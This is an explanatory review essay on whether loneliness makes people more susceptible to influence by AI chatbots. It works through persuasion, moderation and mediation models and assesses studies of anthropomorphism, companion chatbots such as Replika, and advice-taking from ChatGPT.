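# Does Loneliness Make People Easier for AI to Influence?

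## What it means for loneliness to change how much AI influences someone

Loneliness is the painful feeling of having fewer or poorer relationships than one wants. Chatbots that run on large language models, artificial intelligence (AI) systems that produce fluent text, can keep a lonely person company at any hour, and several companies sell them for that purpose. A companion chatbot, such as Replika, is one that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, or that a company designs for those uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, reports that some companion services have tens of millions of users. Researchers have also been testing how much a conversation with an AI system can change what people believe. Many writers have concluded from these two developments that AI will influence lonely people most.

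Krook (2025) states in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that lonely people with poor social networks are among those "at the highest risk of manipulation" by chatbots. Krook's only support for this claim is an open letter that academics wrote in 2023, after a Belgian man who had confided in a chatbot for six weeks took his own life.

Other versions of the claim include a mechanism, usually anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to things that are not human. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) lists loneliness among the mental states that a model can exploit, and holds that anthropomorphic appeals work especially well on people who are looking for social connection. The research it cites on loneliness is about how much people tell companion agents, not how far they change their minds. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), which deals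 with chatbots and mental illness, describes a further step, in which users who come to trust and depend emotionally on a chatbot may struggle to tell when to doubt its answers, particularly if they are insecure in their relationships with people. It also acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that anthropomorphism makes people easier to sway.

Taken apart, the claim has five premises:

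1. Lonely people attribute more mind to chatbots than other people do.
2. Attributing a mind to a chatbot makes a person defer to it more, that is, shift a judgement or an action towards the chatbot's answer because it is the chatbot's answer.
3. The same conversation therefore moves lonely people further.
4. Lonely people also talk with chatbots more and grow more dependent on them.
5. Average measures of AI influence therefore understate the risk to lonely people.

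Each of these could be true while others are false. Lonely people might attribute more of a mind to a chatbot without being more influenced by it. Or a single conversation might influence them no more than it would anyone else, but they might still be more influenced overall because they have more conversations.

The word "mind" can also mean two different things. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, separate agency (planning, self-control, communication) from experience (feeling, pain, pleasure, consciousness), and note that someone can consider a system competent without thinking that it feels. A person who thinks a chatbot is clever has an obvious reason to take its advice. It is less clear why thinking that it has feelings would make someone more likely to take its advice, yet a lonely person presumably hopes for a companion that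 has feelings.

### Loneliness and the states that resemble it

*Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (World Health Organization, 2025) distinguishes loneliness, a painful feeling about the gap between the connections a person wants and those they have, from social isolation, an objective shortage of connections. A student who eats with her five housemates every night but feels that none of them knows her is lonely but not isolated. She may also be cheerful about her studies, have no special fear of rejection, and want to spend a quiet hour reading alone tonight. A retired man who lives alone, sees one neighbour a week and likes it that way is isolated but not lonely.

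Researchers usually measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale. In the 20-item version, respondents rate statements such as "I am no longer close to anyone" from 0 (never) to 3 (often), and researchers add up the answers for a total between 0 and 60. Shorter forms are common. In *Impact of Loneliness and Social Support on Acute Health Service Use*, adults with lung disease answered three questions about how often they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others. *The impact of loneliness and social adaptation on depressive symptoms* uses eight items, one of which, "People are around me but not with me", could describe the student's experience in her house. Researchers mostly measure social isolation by counting things, such as how many relatives and friends a person hears from in a month, or by recording whether the person lives alone.

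Of two people with the same loneliness score, one may have been lonely for a week and the other for ten years. Haihambo, Layiwola and colleagues (2025), in *Loneliness and social conformity*, point out that loneliness scales often don't measure duration. They propose that recent loneliness pushes people to reconnect and go along with others, whereas chronic loneliness leads to distrust and avoidance. The theory still needs testing, but if it is right, a study that mixes the two groups could find no effect of loneliness because two opposite effects cancelled out.

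Desire to connect is the wish for company, talk or support right now. Someone with a close family and many friends may feel it strongly when stuck overnight in a strange airport. In a three-week trial of Replika, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) measured it separately from loneliness because chronically lonely people may distrust others, and so may have less urge to approach anyone, including a chatbot. Participants rated three statements from 1 to 5, about wanting or needing someone to talk to, support, and company "right now", and the researchers averaged the ratings.

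Attachment anxiety is a lasting tendency to fear rejection and to seek closeness and reassurance. A happily married man with many friends has it if he reads every unanswered message as a sign that his wife is losing interest. Psychologists commonly measure it with the Experiences in Close Relationships questionnaire, in which people rate statements on topics such as fear of abandonment. Low mood is sadness or loss of interest, and it can affect someone who has a close family and would rather see nobody. A standard measure is the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire, on which people report how often symptoms of depression have troubled them over the past two weeks.

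Many people have several of these at once, so if a study measures only loneliness, an apparent effect of loneliness may really come from low mood or attachment anxiety. Similarly, a result about people who want company right now may not apply to people with high scores on the UCLA scale.

### What counts as influence

The outcomes differ as much as the states do. Conformity means adjusting one's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour to match those of a group. Haihambo and colleagues describe two sources of it. Under normative influence, people go along to gain acceptance or avoid rejection. Under informational influence, they go along because they think the others know better. A lonely person might plausibly care more about being accepted by a group of people, but it is less clear that anyone wants to be accepted by a chatbot. That would depend largely on whether they attribute a mind to it.

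Advice-following concerns a single adviser and usually a question with a better or worse answer. A common measure is the share of the distance to the advice that a person travels:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who first guesses 40, hears 60 from an AI and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

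Attitude change is a shift in how much a person agrees with a statement. Researchers express it as a persuasive effect, the average difference in agreement between people who had a persuasive conversation or read a persuasive message and a control group who did not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* collects experimental estimates of these effects in percentage points. Attitude change need not involve deference. Someone who finds an AI's argument convincing might find it just as convincing in a newspaper. So even if mind attribution increases deference, it may not affect persuasion that works through arguments.

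Emotional dependence is different again. In the same report, the term covers intense need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, and persistent negative feelings. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) distinguishes emotional dependency from reliance on an AI system's judgement, and says that repeated conversation is enough to produce emotional dependency. It can take time to form, so trials such as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) follow people for weeks, whereas a persuasive effect can appear after ten minutes. A man may be distraught when his companion app goes offline but ignore its views on taxation, while another may let a chatbot he has no feelings about make all his investment decisions. Evidence of dependence is therefore not evidence of persuasion, though dependence might lead to persuasion.

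### Loneliness as a moderator

A moderator is a characteristic that changes the size of an effect. The premise that the same conversation moves lonely people further is a claim about moderation, and it has an exact form. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns people either to discuss a policy with an AI system or to do an unrelated task, and then asks all of them how strongly they support the policy, from 0 to 100. The standard model is:

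Y = b0 + b1·T + b2·L + b3·(T×L)

Y is the person's answer. T is 1 for someone who had the AI conversation and 0 for someone in the control group. L is loneliness, rescaled here so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) above it. Then b0 is the expected answer of a person of average loneliness who had no conversation, b1 is the effect of the conversation on such a person, and b2 is how much lonelier people differ from others when no AI is involved. To find the effect of the conversation on any particular person, subtract the expected answer without it from the expected answer with it:

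(b0 + b1 + b2·L + b3·L) − (b0 + b2·L) = b1 + b3·L

The term with b2 drops out. Only b3 makes the effect depend on loneliness, so b3 is the moderation claim. If it is positive, the conversation moves lonelier people further in the intended direction; if it is zero, it moves everyone equally; if it is negative, lonelier people are harder to move. Two invented cases show the difference, both with b0 = 50 and b1 = 4:

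| | Loneliness | Support without AI | Support after AI | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b2 = 5, b3 = 0 | Average | 50 | 54 | 4 |
| b2 = 5, b3 = 0 | One standard deviation above | 55 | 59 | 4 |
| b2 = 0, b3 = 2 | Average | 50 | 54 | 4 |
| b2 = 0, b3 = 2 | One standard deviation above | 50 | 56 | 6 |

If b2 is 5 and b3 is 0, lonelier people finish with more support for the policy, 59 compared with 54. A researcher who questioned people only after the conversation might conclude that the AI system had swayed the lonely ones more, even though they already supported the policy more before it began. A researcher could make the same mistake with trust, because lonely people could report more trust in AI on every questionnaire and still respond to a given conversation exactly as others do.

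A correlation between loneliness and chatbot use is even weaker evidence, because it doesn't measure influence. It shows who uses chatbots but not why. Loneliness may lead people to chatbots, heavy use may make people lonelier by leaving less time for friends, or something else, such as losing a job, may cause both.

Researchers can assign conversations at random but not loneliness, so a positive b3 shows that the effect is larger among lonely people without showing that loneliness is the reason. The reason might instead be low mood or age, which researchers can check by giving each its own interaction with T. The limits of the scale can also distort b3, because people who already stand at 95 out of 100 have little room to move up, however suggestible they are. Detecting b3 usually takes far more participants than detecting b1, so a null result from a small trial is weak evidence that loneliness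 makes no difference.

### Mind attribution as a mediator

A mediator is a step through which a cause produces its effect. In the claim about lonely people, the mediator is mind attribution, which loneliness increases and which in turn increases deference. Guingrich and Graziano predicted a similar chain before running their trial. They expected people with a stronger desire to connect to anthropomorphise Replika more, and the conversations to have a larger effect on those people's relationships with family and friends as a result. Because the trial's outcome was a change in human relationships, it didn't test deference.

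An indirect effect like this gets weaker with each step. In the simplest linear model, the effect through a mediator is the product of the effects at the two steps. Suppose one extra standard deviation of loneliness adds 0.2 standard deviations of mind attribution, and one extra standard deviation of mind attribution adds 0.2 of deference. Then one extra standard deviation of loneliness would add 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 standard deviations of deference through mind attribution, which would be hard to notice in practice.

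Loneliness may also affect deference in other ways, some of which could reduce it. If lonely people are warier of outside opinions in general, and this lowers their deference by 0.1, the total effect is 0.04 − 0.1 = −0.06. The first two premises would then both be true, but lonely people would still defer slightly less than others. So even the best evidence about mind attribution cannot settle whether lonely people defer more, and researchers have to measure that directly.

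### Susceptibility and exposure

Susceptibility is how far a given conversation moves a person, or b1 + b3·L. Exposure is how often, how long and on what subjects the person talks with an AI system. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) separates the two in its account of why people respond differently to chatbots. It treats attachment style and the tendency to anthropomorphise as characteristics of the user, and puts "dosage" in an outer layer that covers the relationship over time.

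Suppose two users each move 2 points per conversation, but one has 5 conversations a month and the other has 20. If these shifts simply add up, the first user moves 10 points in the month and the second moves 40. If the second user is the lonelier one, loneliness is associated with four times as much total influence, even though b3 is zero. If the lonelier user were harder to persuade and moved only 1 point per conversation, they would still move 20 points in the month, twice as far as the other user.

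The simple sum overstates the effect because it ignores fading (attitudes drift back after a conversation) and saturation (later conversations add less, since the person has already heard the arguments or has little room left to move). Suppose each conversation moves a person only 90% as far as the one before. The first user's total is then about 8 points and the second's about 18, a little over twice as much instead of four times. Fading would change these figures again, by an amount that depends on how quickly attitudes drift back and how the conversations are spaced. The subject of the conversations also matters. Twenty conversations about a bad day at work won't change anyone's views on immigration if immigration never comes up.

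Outside the laboratory, susceptibility and exposure are harder to separate. Fabes and colleagues observe that a chatbot with memory adapts to its user, so a person at interaction 500 is using a meaningfully different chatbot from the one at interaction 10. Long exposure may therefore change the effect of each conversation. A chatbot might also treat lonely users differently from the start. An experiment that gives everyone the same conversation would miss both possibilities, because its b3 reflects differences between people and not differences in how the AI system behaves towards them.

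The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that people with existing mental health problems may use AI more heavily and may also be more prone to having their symptoms amplified by it. The same two possibilities apply to lonely people, and they affect what an average can show. If everyone is equally susceptible, the average effect of a conversation is accurate for lonely users too, but it doesn't reflect how many conversations they have. If susceptibility differs, the average is wrong for them even for a single conversation. Suppose a conversation moves lonely people 4 points and everyone else 2, and that one person in six is lonely, as WHO estimates is the case worldwide. The average is then about 2.3 points, which is close to right for most users but more than 40% too low for lonely ones. If b3 had the opposite sign, so that a conversation moved lonely people less than everyone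 else, the average would overstate the effect on them. They could then be the group AI influences most only because of their exposure, or because results were weighted by conversation instead of by user.

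## Do lonely people see more mind in machines?

The idea that lonely people see more of a mind in things comes from a theory older than chatbots. In *On seeing human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo tried to explain why people treat some non-human things as if they had human motives, intentions or emotions, and why they do so more on some occasions than on others. Their three-factor theory gives three causes:

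1. Elicited agent knowledge. Knowledge about people comes easily to mind and seems to fit the thing in question. A machine that answers in full sentences brings a person to mind more readily than a kettle does.
2. Effectance motivation, a term that Waytz traces in *Making meaning by seeing human* to work by White in 1959. People want to understand, predict and control their surroundings. Someone whose printer keeps failing may decide that it is being stubborn, which at least explains the failures.
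3. Sociality motivation. People want contact and affiliation, and someone who can't get enough of it from other people may look for it in a pet or a gadget.

In this theory, loneliness acts indirectly, through the third factor, the wish for contact. It matters only if it strengthens that wish, which it may not do in everyone. It is also unclear how much loneliness should matter with a chatbot. A chatbot writes like a person, so the first factor is already strong for every user, and loneliness may have little left to add. Unlike an alarm clock, though, a chatbot replies, so a lonely person has more to gain from treating it as a person.

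### Gadgets, gods and pets

*Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008), by the same three psychologists and Scott Akalis, tested the third factor in three studies. In the first, participants answered questions about their loneliness and rated gadgets, including a pillow and an alarm clock that moves away from the sleeper, on human qualities such as free will. Lonelier people gave the gadgets higher ratings. The sample was 20 people, according to John Protzko's review accompanying *Are loneliness and free will beliefs associated with anthropomorphism?* (Chambers, 2022). At that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so such a study can detect a strong relationship but will usually miss a modest one.

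The other two studies made people feel lonely instead of measuring how lonely they already were. In one method, participants filled in a personality questionnaire, and the researchers then falsely told some of them that they were the type to end up alone. Feeling lonely increased belief in supernatural beings such as God in the second study, and led people to describe pets in more human terms in the third. The third study also tested whether any unpleasant state would have the same effect, and the results suggested that it would not.

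Neither of these outcomes involved a machine. Guingrich and Graziano write that people who expected to end up alone "ascribed more mind to AI agents" in the 2008 work, but only its first study was about technology. That study, the original evidence that loneliness makes people see a mind in machines, found a correlation among 20 people who rated household gadgets, with no experimental manipulation.

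Jennifer Bartz, Kristina Tchalova and Can Fenerci repeated the gadget study with 178 people in *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* (2016), and again found that lonelier people anthropomorphised more. In a sample that size, a correlation as small as about 0.15 is statistically significant, so they could have replicated the result with a much weaker relationship than the original study needed for significance.

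The Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism* also describes an experiment the researchers added. Some participants thought of someone important to them whom they could trust. They listed six of that person's traits, imagined being with them, and wrote a few sentences about it. Others did the same for an acquaintance. Everyone then read about four gadgets and rated them. Those who had thought about someone close anthropomorphised the gadgets less. This is better evidence of cause than the correlation, because the researchers decided who thought about whom. But showing that a feeling of connection can reduce anthropomorphism isn't quite the same as showing that long-term loneliness increases it.

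Bartz and her colleagues found that attachment anxiety predicted anthropomorphism more strongly than loneliness did. Attachment avoidance, a tendency to keep others at a distance, did not predict it. Anxious and avoidant people are both insecure in their relationships, but only anxious people seek closeness. Bartz took this as a sign that people anthropomorphise when they are actively seeking support.

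*Social Connection Modulates Perceptions of Animacy* (Powers, Worsham and colleagues, 2014) found a similar pattern in how people see faces. Students looked at photographs of dolls and statues blended with photographs of people, and judged whether each face was alive. On average, they began to see life consistently when a face was about 69% human. Among 29 students, those with a stronger need to belong tended to have a lower threshold for seeing life (r = −0.37, 95% confidence interval −0.65 to −0.01). A second study gave 42 students false feedback like that used in the 2008 paper. Those told that their future would be lonely had an average threshold of 66% human, compared with 73% for those told to expect lasting relationships.

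The difference is large by the standards of psychology, but the samples are small and the first interval almost reaches zero. Judging whether a blend of doll and human is alive is also very different from judging whether a chatbot has feelings. The questionnaire in the first study measured the desire to belong, not loneliness.

### The large replication

*Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism* (Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues, 2024) reports the most demanding test of the correlation. The study was a registered report, which means that reviewers accepted the plan before the researchers collected any data. This stops researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the most interesting answer, and it commits the reviewers to accepting the paper whatever it finds. The 885 participants, recruited online in the United States, rated gadgets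 and pets and answered questions about supernatural beings. The study therefore covered all three categories from the 2008 research, but it measured only correlations and didn't try to make anyone feel lonely.

The researchers found "weak-to-no empirical support" for the original result. Chris Chambers, the editor who handled the report, concluded in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism* (2024) that it was broadly a non-replication. A lack of participants doesn't plausibly explain this, because a study with 885 people has roughly an 85% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.1 and is almost certain to detect one near the 0.44 that the first study needed.

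The measurements are a more serious worry. The replicators' published response to reviewers at Peer Community in Registered Reports, *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #750*, describes two problems. One is a floor effect: many people gave the lowest ratings available. If almost everybody denies that an alarm clock has intentions, the ratings can't reveal a difference between lonely people and contented people. The original paper did not report average ratings for gadgets, so nobody can tell whether participants in 2008 gave higher ratings.

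The other problem is that measures which were all supposed to capture anthropomorphism correlated only weakly with each other. Noisy measures shrink correlations in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability runs from 0, for pure noise, to 1, for a perfect measure. Suppose the true correlation were 0.2, and the reliabilities were 0.9 for loneliness and 0.5 for anthropomorphism. The observed correlation would then be 0.2 × √0.45, or about 0.13, which a sample of 885 would still detect almost every time. Ordinary noise could therefore hide a very small relationship but probably not a moderate one. The weak correlations may also mean that there is no single tendency to anthropomorphise. Someone may treat a dog as an equal but see no mind in an alarm clock, for example. In that case, the claim that lonely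 people anthropomorphise more is too vague to be true or false.

In the same data, people who thought a gadget was easier to control anthropomorphised it less, as another part of the theory, effectance motivation, would suggest. The gadget ratings were therefore sensitive enough to show some relationship, so a floor effect is less likely to fully explain why loneliness had no detectable effect. However, people rated control and human qualities for the same gadgets in the same sitting, which alone can produce a correlation.

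There is also a dispute about the gadgets, which the replicators reused unchanged from 2008. A rolling alarm clock may have seemed uncanny then but quaint to people who own a talking speaker. Protzko, reviewing the results, called this a trap, because critics can dismiss a failed replication for using old materials, but if the researchers had chosen newer gadgets, critics could have said that it wasn't a replication. The replicators accept that the old gadgets might have contributed to the failure. They argue, however, that such objections are easy to make once the result is known, and that comparing many replications with old and new materials would be better. Either way, the objection does little to support claims about chatbots, because if the effect appeared only with a few novelties in 2008, it was never good evidence about how lonely people see a chatbot in 2026.

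The replication makes Bartz's larger correlation hard to interpret, since both studies recruited online and asked about gadgets. The replication deserves more weight because it was a registered report, with five times as many people and less freedom in how to analyse the data. A true correlation close to zero or slightly above it would be compatible with both results. The replication does not contradict Bartz's experiment, which it did not repeat.

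### Three weeks with Replika

The trial by Guingrich and Graziano comes closer to this question, because participants judged a chatbot they were using. The researchers randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The trial was completed by 155 people, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games. On days 7, 14 and 21, participants rated their chatbot or game on 22 items covering experience (such as whether it could feel pain or love), agency, consciousness and general human likeness.

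The researchers had preregistered the predictions that people who were lonelier on day 1 would anthropomorphise Replika more, and that people with a stronger desire to connect would too. They tested both with Spearman's ρ, which measures how closely two rankings of the same people agree, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Correlation with anthropomorphism | Day 7 | Day 14 | Day 21 | Average of the three |
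|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, Replika group | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Desire to connect, Replika group | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Desire to connect, word-game group | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Loneliness had almost no correlation with the ratings (0.03). With 78 people, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.25, so a weak link is possible but a strong one is unlikely. Desire to connect was clearly positively correlated with the ratings, and the gap between the two correlations is larger than chance would usually produce in a group of this size. People who wanted company did not give the word games higher ratings, which suggests that they don't simply give higher ratings on every questionnaire.

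Guingrich and Graziano also looked for the best predictors among 29 characteristics measured on day 1. Desire to connect remained a predictor in both statistical models. In the more cautious model, which shrinks unreliable coefficients towards zero, its coefficient was only 0.03, compared with 0.25 for a positive personal attitude to AI. People's existing feelings about AI may therefore have mattered more than their desire to connect. With 29 candidate predictors and only 78 people, these models are more useful for generating hypotheses than for testing them.

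The trial's main claim is that anthropomorphism mediates the link between desire to connect and the chatbot's reported effect on a person's social life. In the Replika group, desire to connect was associated with more anthropomorphism (a path of 0.54), which was associated with a larger reported effect (a path of 0.30). The product of these paths is an indirect effect of about 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.33. The direct path, which leaves out anthropomorphism, was 0.13 and not significant. On these figures, anthropomorphism accounts for about 57% of the total association between desire to connect and the reported effect.

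The researchers randomly assigned people to use Replika, but they did not randomly assign desire to connect or anthropomorphism. The mediation model compares people within the Replika group, so both of its paths are correlations. Someone enthusiastic about AI might see more of a mind in Replika and also be more likely to say it helped, without one causing the other. Replika could not have created the desire to connect, because the researchers measured it on day 1. But people rated Replika's mind and its effects on them in the same surveys, so the effects could have led them to see more of a mind in it.

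The word-game results are a reason to doubt that second path. Some participants attributed human qualities to the games, and those who did also reported larger effects on their social lives. The path was 0.31, almost identical to the 0.30 for Replika. Attributing human qualities to a word game is unlikely to have changed anyone's friendships, so part of this correlation may come from how people fill in questionnaires. The mediation disappeared in the word-game group only because the first path did.

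The outcome measure also has weaknesses. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how harmful or helpful the chatbot had been for their social interactions and for their relationships with family and friends. The researchers then used each answer's distance from the neutral score of 4, so answers of 2 and 6 counted as equally large effects. People who saw more of a mind in Replika thought it had affected their social lives more, mostly for the better, but anthropomorphism showed no relationship with their scores on a separate 18-item scale of social health.

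Guingrich and Graziano also tested whether more vulnerable people reported larger effects. They used a clustering method to split the Replika group in two, based on loneliness, mental health conditions, social health, self-esteem and neuroticism. The 31 people in the more vulnerable set did not report larger effects than the other 47 (p = 0.40). A comparison of groups this small would often miss a difference below about 0.65 standard deviations, so this is mainly evidence against a large difference. The trial did not measure deference.

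The participants were also paid volunteers. Four weeks after the trial, only 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using it, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group. People who seek out a companion chatbot because they are lonely may respond differently.

### Why wanting company might matter when loneliness does not

One explanation for the trial's result is that the three-factor theory was right about sociality motivation, but loneliness is a poor measure of it. Chambers calls loneliness a "proposed marker" of this motivation. Most items on the UCLA loneliness scale are about what a person lacks, whereas the questions on desire to connect measure the desire directly.

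Long-lasting loneliness may even weaken that wish. *Loneliness and social monitoring* (2020) reviews earlier research and notes that loneliness seems more strongly associated with avoiding others than with approaching them. Guingrich and Graziano point to similar ideas about ostracism, which hold that people withdraw to protect themselves when others shut them out. Haihambo and colleagues propose that recent and chronic loneliness have opposite effects on conformity. The two could therefore also have opposite effects on how much mind people see in machines, and these could cancel out.

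Such wariness may not extend to machines. A woman who avoids people because she expects them to reject her might find a chatbot easier to approach, since it will always answer. She could then want its company while still distrusting people, but she wouldn't necessarily think it had feelings.

The explanation fits some older results. Attachment anxiety and the need to belong both involve wanting closeness, and both predicted the outcome in small studies, attachment anxiety more strongly than loneliness did. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that experiments meant to induce loneliness may have induced a desire to connect instead. This is plausible for the false feedback, because a student who has just been told that she will probably end up alone has a new reason to seek company, and her situation is quite different from long-term loneliness.

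But the explanation came partly after the fact. Guingrich and Graziano had doubts about chronic loneliness before the trial but still predicted that loneliness would matter, and it didn't. The positive result for desire to connect comes from 78 people and needs to be replicated. Most of them also wanted little company at the time. The Replika group's average rating was below 2 on the five-point scale in the first and second weeks, so a minority with strong wishes may have produced much of the correlation. A better test would record how long people have been lonely. If the explanation is right, someone who has been lonely for a month should see more of a mind in a chatbot than someone with the same loneliness score who has been lonely for ten years.

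### Depression, use and the direction of the effect

A much larger survey did find a link with loneliness, though a very small one. In *Depression and the use of conversational AI for companionship among college students*, Lai, Pan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,379 students in China. They used six items on loneliness, the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire for depression, and 11 items on whether AI chatbots have capacities such as thought, self-control, pain and consciousness. The correlation between loneliness and mind perception was 0.10, which is statistically significant in a sample this large but means that loneliness accounted for only about 1% of the variation in mind perception.

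The positive correlation between loneliness and seeing a mind in chatbots disappears once depression is controlled for. More depressed students tended to be lonelier (a correlation of 0.66) and to see more of a mind in chatbots (0.24). Among students with the same level of depression, the correlation between loneliness and mind perception is slightly negative, at about −0.08, while the correlation between depression and mind perception stays at about 0.23 when loneliness is held constant. Lai and colleagues' regression, which also adjusts for age and gender, gives loneliness a small negative coefficient too.

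It is less clear why depression should matter. The three-factor theory does not obviously explain it unless depressed students want support more than other students do, and the survey did not measure that desire separately.

Some research has found the reverse of the usual claim. PsyPost's *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots* reports research by Jianning Dang and Li Liu in which people who felt more connected to others anthropomorphised robots more. The participants did not meet real robots, and the results might differ if they had. Still, the finding fits poorly with the theory that people humanise machines to make up for missing company.

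*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) sets out two rival ideas. On a compensation account, people who lack company should be readier to treat signs of a mind as an invitation to a relationship. On a "rich get richer" account, people already doing well should be readier, because they are freer to explore. The researchers recruited 46 people at places such as fairs, shops and a museum, and had them chat for 15 minutes with a Replika character. People who had attributed more mind to AI beforehand thought the character would make a better companion, but loneliness did not noticeably strengthen or weaken that link. The clearest sign of a difference was among people who felt that their lives had meaning. Their belief in AI's ability to think and plan seemed more strongly linked to how good a companion they thought the character would be. With 46 participants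 and eight such tests, both results are weak evidence. The study also didn't test whether lonely people see more of a mind in AI to begin with.

The study's ratings do show that people attributed more agency than experience to AI. Before the conversation, they rated AI in general an average of 4.2 out of 7 for agency but only 2.3 for experience. After they talked for 15 minutes with a character marketed as a companion, their average rating of its experience was also 2.3. If loneliness does lead people to see more mind in chatbots, it does so despite considerable doubt that chatbots feel anything.

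In the Chinese survey, mind perception correlated much more strongly with how often students used chatbots for companionship (0.39) than with loneliness. Believing that a chatbot has a mind may encourage people to seek its company, but talking to it regularly may also produce the belief. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, describe the anthropomorphism of robots as a loop. A robot's design prompts a first impression, its behaviour confirms or corrects that impression, and the resulting impression affects how people interpret what it does next. They expect that exposure will sometimes weaken anthropomorphism, as novelty fades and people learn how the machine works. There is also experimental evidence for the opposite effect with chatbots, since those that try to build a relationship can shift users' beliefs about whether AI is conscious.

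Phillips and de Visser also separate a person's general tendency to anthropomorphise from their view of a particular machine. Lonely people could be no more prone to anthropomorphise than anyone else, as the gadget replication suggests, and still come to see more of a mind in a chatbot they talk to every night.

Loneliness might then be related to mind perception mainly because lonely people use chatbots more. The survey's figures are compatible with this. Loneliness correlated at 0.19 with companionship use. If loneliness increases use, and use increases mind perception, this route alone would produce a correlation of about 0.07 between loneliness and mind perception, which is most of the 0.10 that Lai and colleagues found. The figures would fit equally well if mind perception came first, because a survey taken at a single time can't show the order of events.

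Loneliness predicted using chatbots for companionship most strongly among students who saw little mind in them, and hardly at all among those who saw a lot. Belief in a mind therefore does not seem to have been what attracted lonely students, many of whom apparently talk to a chatbot for company without thinking that anyone is there.

The Replika trial bears on which comes first, chatbot use or seeing a mind in the chatbot, because it held use nearly constant. Participants in both groups did their daily task on about 6.6 days a week. If lonely people see more of a mind in chatbots only because they use them more, the link should disappear under those conditions, and the trial's correlation of 0.03 is consistent with that. But with 78 chatbot users, the trial could not have distinguished a correlation of 0.03 from the survey's 0.10. To find out which comes first, researchers would have to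 assign lonely and less lonely people to different amounts of chatbot use, and measure mind attribution before the first conversation and after the last.

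## Does seeing a mind in a chatbot lead people to follow it?

Seeing more of a mind in chatbots would make lonely people easier to influence only if people defer more to something they think has a mind. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) warns that believing an AI system is conscious could make people trust it more and be more willing to follow its suggestions.

Older research, known as "computers are social actors", suggests that a machine may not need an apparent mind to influence people. *Perceived anthropomorphism of AI and belongingness need* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this research as showing that people often respond socially to machines that give social cues, even when they know the machines aren't human. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) cites a related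 argument by Fogg that computers can persuade people through praise, reciprocity and similarity, much as other people do. If these responses are automatic, a friendly chatbot could sway someone who is certain that it has no mind. So if people in an experiment comply more with a more human-like chatbot, that doesn't show they did so because they saw a mind in it.

### A clever adviser and a feeling one

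Researchers who study advice usually call the agency side of mind "intelligence", which covers reasoning, planning, memory and knowledge. Believing that a chatbot has these abilities gives people an obvious reason to follow its advice, but could also make them more suspicious, since a clever adviser with plans of its own could be good at deceiving them.

Believing that a chatbot can feel could also make people either more or less likely to follow it. A woman deciding whether to leave her husband may give more weight to advice from a chatbot that she thinks understands heartbreak, or may feel awkward about rejecting it. But feelings can also make an adviser seem moody or biased. For help with her tax return, she would probably prefer a chatbot that didn't seem to have any.

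Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that anthropomorphism makes deference possible without causing it. It makes a chatbot seem like something that could reason or judge, but people follow it only if they also think it knows better than they do. People accept that other people have minds, for example, but don't let just anyone calculate a drug dose. The argument is theoretical, but it can be tested. If it is right, perceived competence should affect deference more than perceived feeling does.

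### Taking ChatGPT's advice

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, a preregistered study, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) tested the two kinds of attribution separately. In July and August 2024, they recruited American adults matched to the census by age and gender, and they analysed the answers of 410.

Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their answer. The advice actually came from people who had done the task earlier, which let the researchers control it. The advice was right about 62% of the time, no more often than the participants were. When it conflicted with their first answer, they switched 58% of the time.

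Participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on its capacity for conscious experience and for 20 mental states, in a separate task before or after the questions. Ten of the states concerned intelligence, such as planning and knowing, and ten concerned experience, such as fear and happiness.

| Attributed to ChatGPT | Average rating | Link with taking its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 59 | Clearly positive |
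| Experience | 12 | Weakly negative |
| Consciousness | 22 | None or slightly negative (r = −0.10) |

Among people who thought ChatGPT had little experience, those who rated its intelligence 10 points higher switched about 3 percentage points more often. The negative link between experience and switching is less certain. It was barely statistically significant in the main analysis (p = 0.042), and because most people rated ChatGPT's experience very low, it depends heavily on the few who rated it higher.

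The consciousness result is the most relevant to the warning about trust. The data were about 50 times more likely if consciousness ratings and advice-taking were uncorrelated than if they were positively correlated. The data were not enough to tell whether the true correlation was zero or slightly negative.

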